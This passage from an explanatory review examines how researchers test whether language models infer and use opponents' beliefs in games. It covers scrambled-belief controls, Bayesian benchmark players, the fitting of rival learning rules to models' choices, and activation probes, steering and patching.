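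Training can fix this inconsistency without improving the forecasts. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues rewarded the model both for accurate forecasts and for steps that followed from one another. After training, more than 99% of its steps were consistent, but its forecast error was 0.117, against 0.078 for the constant forecast. Its forecasts also tended to move in the wrong direction (a correlation of −0.21 with *q*).

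### Withholding the opponent's type

A more direct approach is to train the model on *q* itself. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B recorded matches and the opponent's type, settings and starting state, but not its current beliefs or the equations it used. After training on 240 matches, the model's squared error on 60 new ones fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant's 0.059.

They then removed the specification and asked the model to forecast the same moves from the history alone. On a fresh set of 540 decisions, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. So most of the model's accuracy depended on the tester telling it whom it was facing.

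The model may have had no practice working without the specification. To test this, the researchers continued its training in two ways that differed only in how often the examples included the specification.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error with the specification | Squared error from the history alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Further training, specification always included | 0.009 | 0.049 |
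| Further training, specification included half the time | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Practice without the specification reduced the error of forecasts made from the history alone by about a third, compared with training that always included the specification. When the specification was available, this practice did not make forecasts worse. The improvement came from forecasts of the order-1 and order-2 learners, while forecasts of the order-0 learner, the simplest, got worse. Even with practice, the model did not reliably beat the constant forecast against the order-2 learner.

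The specification combines several things, so the experiment can't show which omission hurt the model's performance most. Removing it also shortens the prompt and changes its form. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers.

### Supplying the opponent's beliefs

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4's ability to infer what the opponent believes separately from its ability to use that information. They first checked that it could do the arithmetic. When GPT-5.4 had the exact update equations and carried forward its earlier calculations, its forecasts were within 0.001 of *q* on 52 of 54 decisions. It failed to finish one of the six matches, which accounts for the other two.

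Without the equations or the opponent's type, the model did much worse. On 216 decisions from 24 matches, its forecasts of *q* had a squared error of 0.064. Asking it to report *b* as well lowered the error to 0.059, a difference well within the margin of error. Its reports of *b* had an error of 0.027, about twice the constant's error of 0.013.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 had to forecast the opponent's move and choose its own on 54 recorded decisions. Each prompt contained a value of *b*, which was GPT-5.4's own estimate, the true value from the simulator, or a true value from a different match.

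Replacing the model's own estimates with the true values raised its rate of best moves from 66.7% to 96.3%, as mentioned earlier. Its expected regret fell by 0.187 points per decision (95% interval 0.105 to 0.270), and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

The values from other matches are the scrambled control. Including a number for what the opponent expects also gives the model a hint that the opponent's expectations matter, much like the instruction to predict first in Akata and colleagues' experiment. Without the control, the improvement might have come from that hint rather than from the content of the belief. The scrambled values give the same hint in the same format, but they are unrelated to the current match.

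GPT-5.4's regret was 0.296 points lower with the true beliefs than with the scrambled ones (95% interval 0.197 to 0.391). Its regret was also about 0.11 points a decision higher with the scrambled beliefs than with its own estimates, so it relied on the supplied number even when the number was wrong.

A model can also respond to a supplied belief without benefiting from it. Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with rewards for accurate forecasts. Replacing true beliefs with scrambled ones changed the model's move in 62 of 600 decisions, but it chose the best move equally often with either kind of belief. A tester who checked only whether the belief affected the model's moves would have counted this as use of an opponent model.

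Earlier studies often lack a scrambled condition. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) compared models that chose a move directly, models that first had to analyse the opponent's options, and models that were given the opponent's best move in the prompt. The opponent's best move followed from the payoffs, so there was no history to learn from. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a comparison in the hidden-role game Werewolf, where some players receive a summary of who is probably a werewolf and others receive the same prompt structure without the summary. As the paper acknowledges, this does not separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the prompt. A third group given a summary from another game would help.

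The benefit of a supplied belief may not be specific to reasoning about minds. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let language models query a separate program about where a household object might be. The program starts with equal odds for every possible container, rules out each one the model has searched and rescales the odds for the rest. The models performed better with access to these beliefs, although no other player was involved. GPT-5.4 may likewise have improved partly because it no longer had to keep track of something hidden.

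Sobotka and colleagues concluded from their repeated games that giving a model more relevant information does not always improve its decisions. A tester can also give the model a belief decoded from its own activations, which is a different test because the information was already inside the model.

### What a two-move game hides

The rise from 66.7% to 96.3% shows that GPT-5.4 responded to the direction of the supplied belief, but not that it used the exact probability. The best move depends only on whether that probability is above or below one half, so a rule such as "hide where he doesn't expect you" is enough to choose it.

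For the same reason, a scrambled belief leads to the right move whenever it falls on the same side of one half as the true belief. If this happens about half the time, a model that follows every supplied belief will still make the right move about half the time. Forecast error is therefore a useful second measure because it detects differences that do not change the move.

Other games have the same problem when one move is a safe default. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model correctly identified a random opponent only 26% of the time but played the best move with a probability of 0.87. Always defecting is the best reply to a random player, and it was also the model's default.

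A game with a different threshold would be a better test. In the Kuhn poker example, a model given Opponent A's true bluffing rate of 60% would have to use the number itself, not just whether it is high or low, to call a one-chip bet and fold to a four-chip bet. Xie and colleagues recommend that future games give opponents matching surface cues but require different moves from a player who tracks beliefs and one who follows a simple habit.

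The sample was also small. The 54 decisions come from six matches, one for each combination of role and recursive opponent. Decisions within a match are not independent, because they share most of their history. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole matches, but six matches give little idea of how much the result would vary with others. The experiment also used recorded histories, so it does not show how many points GPT-5.4 would win in live play, where a better move also changes what the opponent learns.

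### Comparing the model with a fair player

Supplying the true belief sets a standard that no real player could meet. Suppose a model holds the Queen in Kuhn poker against an opponent it has never seen, who is equally likely to be type A, which bluffs with 60% of its Jacks, or type B, which bluffs with 10%. On average, the opponent bets 35% of his Jacks and all his Kings, so the chance that a bet comes from a Jack is 0.35/1.35, or 26%, which makes calling slightly better than folding. If the opponent turns out to be B, scoring the model against a player who knew this would count the call as a 0.64-chip loss, even though it was correct on the evidence.

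A fair comparison uses a Bayesian player that is given the same information as the model. Such a player would be simple to build for the recursive opponents in Xie and colleagues' training experiments, because the opponents' settings never varied and only their order was unknown. It would run all three programs on the recorded history and weight each by the probability it gave to the opponent's moves. Suppose the order-0 program gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.002 and the other two gave it 0.001 each. If all three programs were equally likely at the start, their weights would be 50%, 25% and 25%. If they then gave a particular move in the next round probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the Bayesian player would give it a probability of 0.575.

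Xie and colleagues instead trained a separate predictor on matches of the same kind. Given only the history, its squared error was 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4 on the same matches. So the history contained far more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the predictor had been trained on these opponents and GPT-5.4 had not.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds a fair player for a task with no opponent. A language model manages an importer's orders for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions change, such as congestion at the port and the reliability of a supplier. Each week the model sees noisy signs of these conditions, writes down its reasoning and places an order. The conditions do not react to the orders, so every player can face the same sequence of events.

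The fair player applies Bayes' rule to the same weekly reports, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action on average. It never sees the hidden conditions, but it does know the true probabilities with which they change, while the language model gets only a verbal description. Deb and Krishnan also ran a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the signs. They define

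skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the Bayesian player)

In one sequence, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means the model would have saved money by ignoring the signs.

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Sequences in which it beat the simple rule |
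|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems, usually in the week they began, but some responded much better than others. In one sequence, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified port congestion, ran out of stock and still ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units delayed by the congestion as incoming stock. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although customers bought only about 20 a week.

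Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mostly in acting, not in perceiving. But their measure of perception is generous. A second language model checked whether the written reasoning named a real problem, and there was no penalty for naming one that did not exist. The two models with the lowest skill were also the fastest to name problems, as one would expect if they report problems too readily. A model can also name a problem without knowing how likely it is or how long it will last, and the right order depends on both.

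The four models ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had named a real problem. These rates are misleading on their own. All four models ran out less often in troubled weeks when they had missed the problem, probably because the worst problems are the easiest to notice. Each model played each sequence only once, so scores for single sequences are rough.

A fair player makes it possible to divide a model's losses against a programmed opponent into separate parts:

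loss compared with knowing the opponent exactly = loss from evidence that leaves the answer uncertain + loss from poor inference + loss from poor use

The fair player's loss is the part of the model's loss that is due to uncertain evidence. The tester then works out the best response to the model's stated forecast. Any loss from playing that move beyond the fair player's loss is due to poor inference, and the difference in loss between that move and the model's actual move is due to poor use of the forecast.

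Neither study measured all of these parts. The 0.187 points that GPT-5.4 gained when given true beliefs reflect both poor inference and uncertainty that no player could have removed. Its loss from using its forecasts poorly in hide-and-seek seems to have been close to zero. In a separate test on 54 decisions, every move it chose was the best response to its own forecast, whether it forecast directly, summarised the history first or reasoned through the opponent's beliefs.

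In *STOCKTAKE*, the same model identified 88% of the hidden problems but saved only 62% of what the fair player saved. One likely reason is that the problems are easy to identify from the weekly report (a 16-day wait for a berth means a congested port), while responding to them requires choosing quantities, routes, suppliers and timing. In hide-and-seek, the opponent's beliefs are hard to infer, but there are only two moves to choose from. A finding that a model is bad at inference, or bad at using what it infers, may therefore hold only for the game tested.

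## Fitting rival explanations to a model's choices

The experiments with supplied beliefs need an opponent whose beliefs the tester can look up, but economists and neuroscientists have a method that needs only the record of moves. They write down several rules a player could be following, each giving a probability for the next move, and see which best predicts the player's moves. They developed the method for people and animals, but it also suits commercial language models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect.

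### Three rules for one game

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when she doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The employer scores in the other two cases, so either player loses by being predictable. An employee who flips a coin averages 25 points a round whatever the employer does.

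Suppose in round 1 the employee works, the employer inspects, and the employee earns 50 points. Three rules lead to different choices in round 2.

*Reward learning* ignores the employer. It keeps a value for each option and moves the value of the chosen one towards what it earned:

new value = old value + *η* × (reward − old value)

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. If both options start at 25 points and *η* is 0.3, the estimated value of working rises to 25 + 0.3 × 25 = 32.5, which is 7.5 points above shirking.

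*Fictitious play* tracks the employer's habits. Let *p* be the probability that she does not inspect, and let *m* be 1 if she has just left the employee alone and 0 if she inspected:

new *p* = *p* + *η* × (*m* − *p*)

Starting from one half, *p* falls to 0.35. The advantage of working over shirking is 50 − 100*p*, which is now 15 points.

*Influence play* adds the effect of the employee's own move on the employer, who can save herself an inspection if she expects work:

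new *p* = *p* + *η* × (*m* − *p*) + *κ* × (*a* − *e*)

Here *a* is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if he shirked, *e* is the probability of work that the employer seems to have expected, and *κ* is the weight on this second-order belief. The employee infers *e* from *p*:

*e* = 1/5 − [1/(5*β*)] × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]

*β* measures how consistently a player picks the better option. When *p* is one half, *e* is 0.2. With *κ* at 0.3, *p* becomes 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59, and shirking is now 9 points better than working. After the same success, a player following either of the first two rules repeats the move, while a player using influence play abandons it.

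Influence play would still favour working by 7 points if *κ* were 0.1, and it is the same as fictitious play when *κ* is 0. The two rules therefore often agree, so telling them apart takes many rounds. According to *The social brain*, Hampton and colleagues developed influence play and found that it best accounted for people's behaviour in this game.

### Choosing between the rules

Each rule turns the advantage it calculates for a move into a probability, so that a larger advantage makes the move more likely. If a rule gave four successive moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.20, compared with 0.06 if each move were a coin flip. The researcher tries different values of *η*, *κ* and *β* and keeps those that make the player's actual sequence most probable.

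A rule with more adjustable settings almost always fits better, even if the extra settings capture only noise. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the extreme case of a rule with one setting per choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. One remedy is to test each rule on choices left out of the fitting. Another is to penalise each extra setting, as the Bayesian information criterion does:

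BIC = −2 ln(probability of the sequence) + (number of settings) × ln(number of choices)

The lowest score wins. Over 150 rounds, an extra setting has to make the sequence about 12 times more probable to pay for itself.

The best-fitting rule may be only slightly better than its rivals. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) fitted these rules to the choices and response times of 122 people, some with brain injuries. Influence play had the best (lowest) average score, 306.3, compared with 307.4 for reward learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. For a single typical player, the 1.1 gap between the top two favours influence play by odds of less than two to one.

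Researchers also need to check that the fitting method can find the right answer. In *parameter recovery*, they simulate a player with known settings, fit the rule to the simulated moves and check whether the fitted settings match the known ones. In *model recovery*, they simulate players who follow each rule, fit every rule to every player and count how often the rule that produced the moves fits best.

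Wilson and Collins tested whether model fitting could identify which of five rules a simulated player had used to choose between two slot machines. When the player chose at random, the random rule always fit best. When the player followed the most complex rule, that rule fit best only 30% of the time. But if all five rules were equally likely beforehand, there was a 97% chance that the player had followed the complex rule when it fit best. When the random rule fit best, there was only a 54% chance that the player had chosen at random, because noisy players using other rules also looked random.

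Recovery tests assume that one of the candidate rules is true. The remaining check is to have the best-fitting rule play the game and compare its behaviour with the real player's.

### Language models as employees

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 251 people and 2,099 language model runs in the inspection game and rock, paper, scissors. In the inspection game, 67 people and 399 model runs each played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was a program that used influence play, with settings taken from earlier human players.

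Three of the models also played with social chain-of-thought, the instruction to predict first. GPT-5 did not, because it already reasons before answering.

| Player | Points per round | Points per round, predicting first | Best-fitting rule | Best-fitting rule, predicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | not tested | influence play | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | influence play | not tested |
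| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | reward learning | influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | reward learning | fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | none beat a fixed rate of working | influence play |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, earned about as much as people. Every other group earned significantly less.

DeepSeek's results show why the fits need the simulation check. Without the prediction step, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and almost never changed its choice. Reward learning gave its choices an average probability of about 95%, by far the most accurate prediction for any group whose best-fitting rule is a learning rule. But when the researchers let the fitted rule play on its own, it worked in 66% of rounds. The rule had fit well because, given DeepSeek's real record, it had only to predict more shirking. DeepSeek was not learning from rewards in any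 useful sense, and a sequence with almost no changes reveals little about how a player learns.

The rule that best fit people's choices gave those choices an average probability of about 54%, barely better than chance, but it reproduced how often people worked, how often they switched and what they earned. For GPT-5, the average probability was about 57%. A simulated player using influence play matched GPT-5's rate of working and its earnings, but it switched in 43% of rounds while GPT-5 switched in 53%, so influence play leaves out something about how GPT-5 chose.

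### Why did Gemini earn more with bad predictions?

Making predictions first raised Gemini's earnings by more than half, but its predictions were significantly less accurate than chance. GPT-4.1's predictions were more accurate than chance, and DeepSeek's were no different from chance.

This mostly follows from the payoffs. An employee who works when predicting an inspection and shirks when predicting none wins exactly when the prediction is right, so a player that always follows its predictions has a win rate equal to its prediction accuracy. GPT-4.1 won 55.6% of its rounds, DeepSeek 50.2% and Gemini 44.8%, which matches the pattern in their accuracy. So Gemini probably acted on its predictions, which were poor.

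Gemini earned more with the prediction step because it had played so badly without it. It had won only 28% of its rounds, as one would expect of a player whose habits the employer program had learned. Moves based on wrong but changing predictions are harder to exploit than moves that hardly change. Across the eight groups, those that switched more often also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.74).

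Sohail and colleagues credit the prompt with improving the models' reasoning about the opponent, but that explanation fits only part of the gain. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 points a round, and the first 6.5 only brought it up to the 25 points that choosing by coin flip earns. Nearly all of DeepSeek's gain also went to reaching that score, and Gemini never reached it. To separate better reasoning from breaking the habit, a tester could ask a model to predict something irrelevant before it moves, or tell it to vary its choices. If earnings still rose to about 25, breaking the habit would be enough to explain that rise.

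Influence play, the most sophisticated of the three rules, best fit Gemini's choices after the prompt. The label describes how a player's moves depend on the history, not whether the player's beliefs are accurate.

### Matching the depth of the opponent

The inspection game had only one opponent, so Sohail and colleagues tested whether players adjust to different opponents using a version of rock, paper, scissors from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026). Players face a program that reasons at order 0, 1 or 2, in blocks of 40 rounds.

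Suppose Sally has been playing a lot of paper. If she reasons at order 0, she keeps playing it. If Anne reasons at order 1, she expects paper and plays scissors. If Sally reasons at order 2, she expects Anne's scissors and plays rock. The best reply is always to reason one order above the opponent, so Anne should now play paper.

The CHASE rule describes a player who doesn't know the opponent's order. The player starts with equal probabilities for each order, uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of whichever best explains the opponent's moves, and chooses the best reply to the resulting forecast. A simpler rule, ToMk, also models opponents of increasing order but replaces Bayes' rule with a rough measure of confidence in each. Buergi and colleagues tested CHASE on 553 people in nine versions of the game, and it fit the players' moves better than the other rules tested. In the study's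 recovery test, no other rule fit moves generated by CHASE better than CHASE did.

In Sohail and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 scored higher than both people and DeepSeek against every opponent. Its score rose by 0.057 points a round with each step up in the opponent's order, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. Predicting first did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall score, but it made the score fall less steeply as the opponent's order rose. It also changed DeepSeek's best-fitting rule from CHASE to fictitious play, a less sophisticated rule.

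ToMk fitted GPT-5's choices best, while CHASE was the best fit for people's. The researchers used CHASE to estimate each player's order of reasoning. GPT-5 was most often one order above its opponent in all three cases. People clearly managed this only against order-0 opponents.

Several details weaken the claim that GPT-5 adapts its depth of reasoning. Wilson and Collins advise taking such estimates only from the winning rule, and CHASE did not win for GPT-5, although it fitted equally well without the penalty for extra parameters. The analysis also excluded the 45% of rounds in which no single order of reasoning had a probability above one half. GPT-5's runs did not score reliably higher when CHASE placed them at the right order more often. Each run also faced only one opponent. The researchers joined runs in threes to imitate a person who plays all three opponents, so GPT-5 never had to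 detect a change of opponent.

The comparison with people was also uneven. People had three seconds to choose and no record of earlier rounds, whereas GPT-5 had no time limit and could read the last ten rounds in its prompt. These people may also have been weaker players than usual, since CHASE placed 80 of the 184 (43%) at the highest order, compared with 79% of the players in Buergi and colleagues' sample. GPT-5 beat the people it was compared with, but the margin might shrink if they had the same record and more time.

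### What a good fit leaves open

Fitting rival rules to a model's choices can identify only the best of the rules tested. In the example with Sally and Anne, Anne's reply to an order-2 opponent takes three steps of reasoning and leads her to play paper, the move Sally has been playing. A player who copied the opponent's favourite move would also play paper, without reasoning about anyone. Sohail and colleagues did not include copying among the rules they fitted, so their comparison could not rule it out.

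Buergi and colleagues also ran a four-move version, in which the moves form a circle and each beats only the one before it. In this version, three steps of reasoning lead to a different move than copying does, so it would distinguish the two explanations for a language model's choices.

GPT-5 must have picked up something about its opponents, because no single habit of this kind beats all three. In that sense, it had an opponent model and used it. It is unclear whether it chose its moves by reasoning about what the opponent expected or by finding a pattern in ten rounds of text. Xie and colleagues point out that, in general, such fits "need not identify the LLM's own computation".

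In their own results, GPT-5.4, a later model, reported its opponents' beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of one half. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-5 finding, because the two experiments measured different things. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's order of reasoning from its moves and never asked it what its opponent believed, while GPT-5.4 had to state a probability. A player can choose good moves even if its forecast is poor.

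A player may need only a short verbal description of its opponent's strategy to win. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) told a language-model agent in plain language what strategies its seven rock, paper, scissors opponents were following, and it won more than 80% of its games against six of them. GPT-5 could have done well with a description such as "it plays whatever beats my usual move", which contains no probability for it to report.

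The opponents also differed, despite their similar labels. In rock, paper, scissors, an order-0 opponent only repeats its favourite moves. In hide-and-seek, the order-0 learner tracks the other player's habits and responds to them, as an order-1 opponent does in rock, paper, scissors. The hardest opponent GPT-5 faced is therefore roughly equivalent to the middle one GPT-5.4 faced.

Testing one model in one game would settle more than comparing two models in two games. GPT-5 could play the same blocks while the tester uses a copy of each conversation to ask it for the probability of each of the opponent's moves. The tester would then compare GPT-5's answers with the opponent's true probabilities and with the forecasts of the best-fitting rule. If the rule's forecasts were accurate and GPT-5's answers were not, its moves would be consistent with better forecasts than the ones it reports. If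 both were poor, its wins would probably come from a shortcut that none of the rules being compared describes.

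## Reading and steering beliefs inside the model

Fitting rules to GPT-5's moves can't establish how it chose them, and outsiders can't look inside the model because OpenAI does not publish its weights. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their Llama and Qwen models, so anyone can download one, run it and record what it computes as it chooses a move.

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. A combination of these numbers might represent a belief such as "this opponent bluffs a lot", though no single number is likely to.

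### How to train a probe

Suppose a model is playing Kuhn poker, and the tester wants to know whether it has worked out which opponent it faces: A, who bluffs with 60% of his Jacks, or B, who bluffs with 10%. The tester records several thousand games, saves the activations at the last token before each move, and notes who the opponent really was. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

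probability of Opponent A = *s*(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *c*)

Here *s* is the function that turned log-odds into probabilities for the hide-and-seek learners. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c*, but not the language model, until the probabilities match the true opponents as closely as possible.

The tester then scores the probe on games left out of training. Sobotka and colleagues recorded 4,000 repeated games, trained their probes on 65% of them, used 15% to choose settings such as which layer to read, and kept 20% for the final score. They read the last token because the model computes its choice there, so anything that affects the move has to reach that token.

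A high score can still mislead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target. If A also happened to make larger bets, the probe might be detecting bet size. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise, which the tester can check for by shuffling the labels and retraining it. If the retrained probe still scores well, the original score means little.

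### When the probe does the counting

A harder problem is that the probe may do the inference itself. Suppose the activations contain only a copy of the record, with a 1 for each round in which the opponent bluffed and a 0 for every other round. The model has not counted the bluffs, but a probe that gives every round the same weight will add them up, and the tester will conclude that the model knows the bluffing rate.

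In the fifteenth round of a repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues could read the opponent's individual past moves from Llama 3.1 70B's activations. The first and last moves were the easiest to read, and the middle ones were the hardest.

As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw game information instead of the activations. This probe's inputs were every past move and payoff, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the candidate strategies named in the prompt. They compared the two probes on three targets in Llama 3.1 70B's repeated games.

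| What the probe had to recover | Probe on the raw information | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays each move | nearly as good | slightly better |
| The Nash equilibrium of the game | chance level | clearly above chance |
| Which of two described types the opponent is | chance level | clearly above chance |

The first target is close to a simple count, so a weighted sum can find it. The other two require multiplying quantities that change from game to game. A weighted sum of the raw information can't do that, so something in the model must have done the multiplying.

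Even if a probe can predict the opponent's type from a layer, the model may not have computed the type in order to use it. Each layer mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, and the probe may find a mixture that predicts the type but plays no role in the model's choices. Training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from mixing alone. Sobotka and colleagues did not report such a test, and they ran the raw-information control only for the repeated games, not for their card game or word game.

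When cards are hidden, the natural control for a probe is a card counter, which spreads probability evenly over every card that could be in the opponent's hand. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a neural network, not a language model, that learned to play Indian rummy. A probe on the network's activations identified 47.2% of the opponent's cards with its top 13 guesses, 9.9 percentage points more than the card counter. The difference must come from how the opponent drew and discarded, because the card counter already uses all the other information.

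### Testing whether the model uses the information

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that researchers can observe in a model's activations from information that the model uses. A probe shows only that the information is observable. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

In *steering*, researchers add a vector that should shift the model's belief, for example towards "this opponent bluffs often". If the model uses that belief, it should call more often. In *patching*, they replace some activations with those from a run on a different prompt. In *ablation*, they switch off one component of the network.

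Steering a model towards the belief that its opponent bluffs often may change its play without changing that belief, because a large push to its activations in any direction will disturb it. A random push of the same size should therefore not have the same effect as the steering. It also helps to know how the model would play if the opponent really did bluff often, because successful steering should produce that play.

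### Characters in stories

Researchers first applied these methods to stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The team added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained probes to detect whether the statement was true and, separately, whether Noor believed it.

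The probes read the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at detecting what Noor believed, but on a small group in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80%.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads towards "Noor believes this, and it is false" and asked the models what the character believed.

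| Model | Steering | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

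Steering in a random direction had almost no effect, so the results depend on the direction used. Steering nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral-7B got right in both versions. DeepSeek-7B improved on false beliefs but got no better at telling the two versions apart. Steering seems to have made the model more likely to answer "she doesn't know", whether or not the character knew.

The effect was also smaller on questions about what the character would do. On the false-belief versions, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose only from 30% to 41%. Models struggled with the same step from belief to behaviour in *SimpleToM*.

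The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up research in which the internal record of the facts stayed fairly stable, while the record of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. Steering can also change more than the belief. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity detected more processing of emotion and less questioning and analysis in the steered model. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding explains the gain. It is at least as likely that steering changed many things at once, in which case the higher score doesn't show which change mattered.

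### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which a model answers a question about what a character believes. In the paper's stories, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the model has to say what Carla believes her container holds.

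The team patched activations between pairs of stories, copying those at the last token of the second story into the same place in the first, one layer at a time. In the second story of a pair, Carla goes first and fills her container with tea.

Copying activations from the second story into the first at a late layer of Llama-3-70B changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if that layer already encoded the answer word. But copying them at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The activations at those layers apparently encoded something like "the first drink mentioned", which was tea in the second story and beer in the first.

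Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a *lookback*. While reading a story, the model marks which person, container and drink came first or second, and stores these marks together at the word for the drink. When asked what a person believes a container holds, it uses the person and container to find whether the right drink came first or second, then retrieves the word for that drink. A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookup, which lets the model use what Carla knows when answering about Bob.

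The evidence is strong for these stories, since the team predicted a surprising wrong answer and the model gave it. They tested 80 pairs at each step, all of which the model had answered correctly before patching, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The mechanism is also general bookkeeping that would work as well for matching cars to parking spaces as for matching people to beliefs.

This matters for probes because the model does most of the computation before it represents the answer itself. A probe for "beer" or "coffee" in layer 40 could fail even though the model was about to reply correctly. The lookup also seems to depend on the question naming a person and an object. A request for a move names neither, which may be one reason models can state a belief when asked but not use it when they play.

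*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that designs and runs its own experiments on language models. The agents gave Pythia-1B, a small research model, sentences saying that someone believed something false, for example that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles. Switching off (ablating) one attention head cut the model's accuracy at reporting these beliefs from 86% to 34% and barely changed its general ability to predict text. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy at reporting the facts from 78% to 21%, while its accuracy at reporting the beliefs rose to 100%.

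So separate parts of the model handle the two questions. But the prompt states the belief, so the first head may just copy "Los Angeles" from it. In a game, nobody tells the model what the opponent believes.

### Hidden cards and hidden states

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small transformer, the size of GPT-2, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. It learned only to predict missing parts of the written record of each hand.

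A linear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair or two pair, about 80% of the time, and a more flexible two-layer probe did so about 98% of the time. The flexible probe's estimates of the player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the true chance, so they explained about a third of its variation.

The title refers to beliefs, but neither result is about an opponent's cards. The type of hand follows from cards the model can see. The chance of winning depends on what others might hold, but a probe can estimate it roughly from the player's own cards. That chance was also easiest to read in the earliest layers, closest to the raw input, as one would expect if the probe were computing much of the estimate itself. Kamel and colleagues describe probes for the range of hands an opponent might hold, and edits to test their effect, but report no results for either.

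Better evidence of an internal belief comes from a task with no opponent. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used hidden Markov models, which are programs that move at random between a few hidden states. At each step the program prints a letter, with odds that depend on its current state. This resembles an opponent whose mood changes at random and shows only in her moves. The belief is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far, which can be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule.

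The team gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 of these programs. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, while probes trained on shuffled beliefs recovered almost nothing. For many of the programs, the activations also contained more information about the hidden state than the odds of the next letter alone.

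Replacing the belief at the last ten letters shifted the model's predictions to those the new belief implied, but only when the change was made in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come from the part of the belief that directly encodes the next letter.

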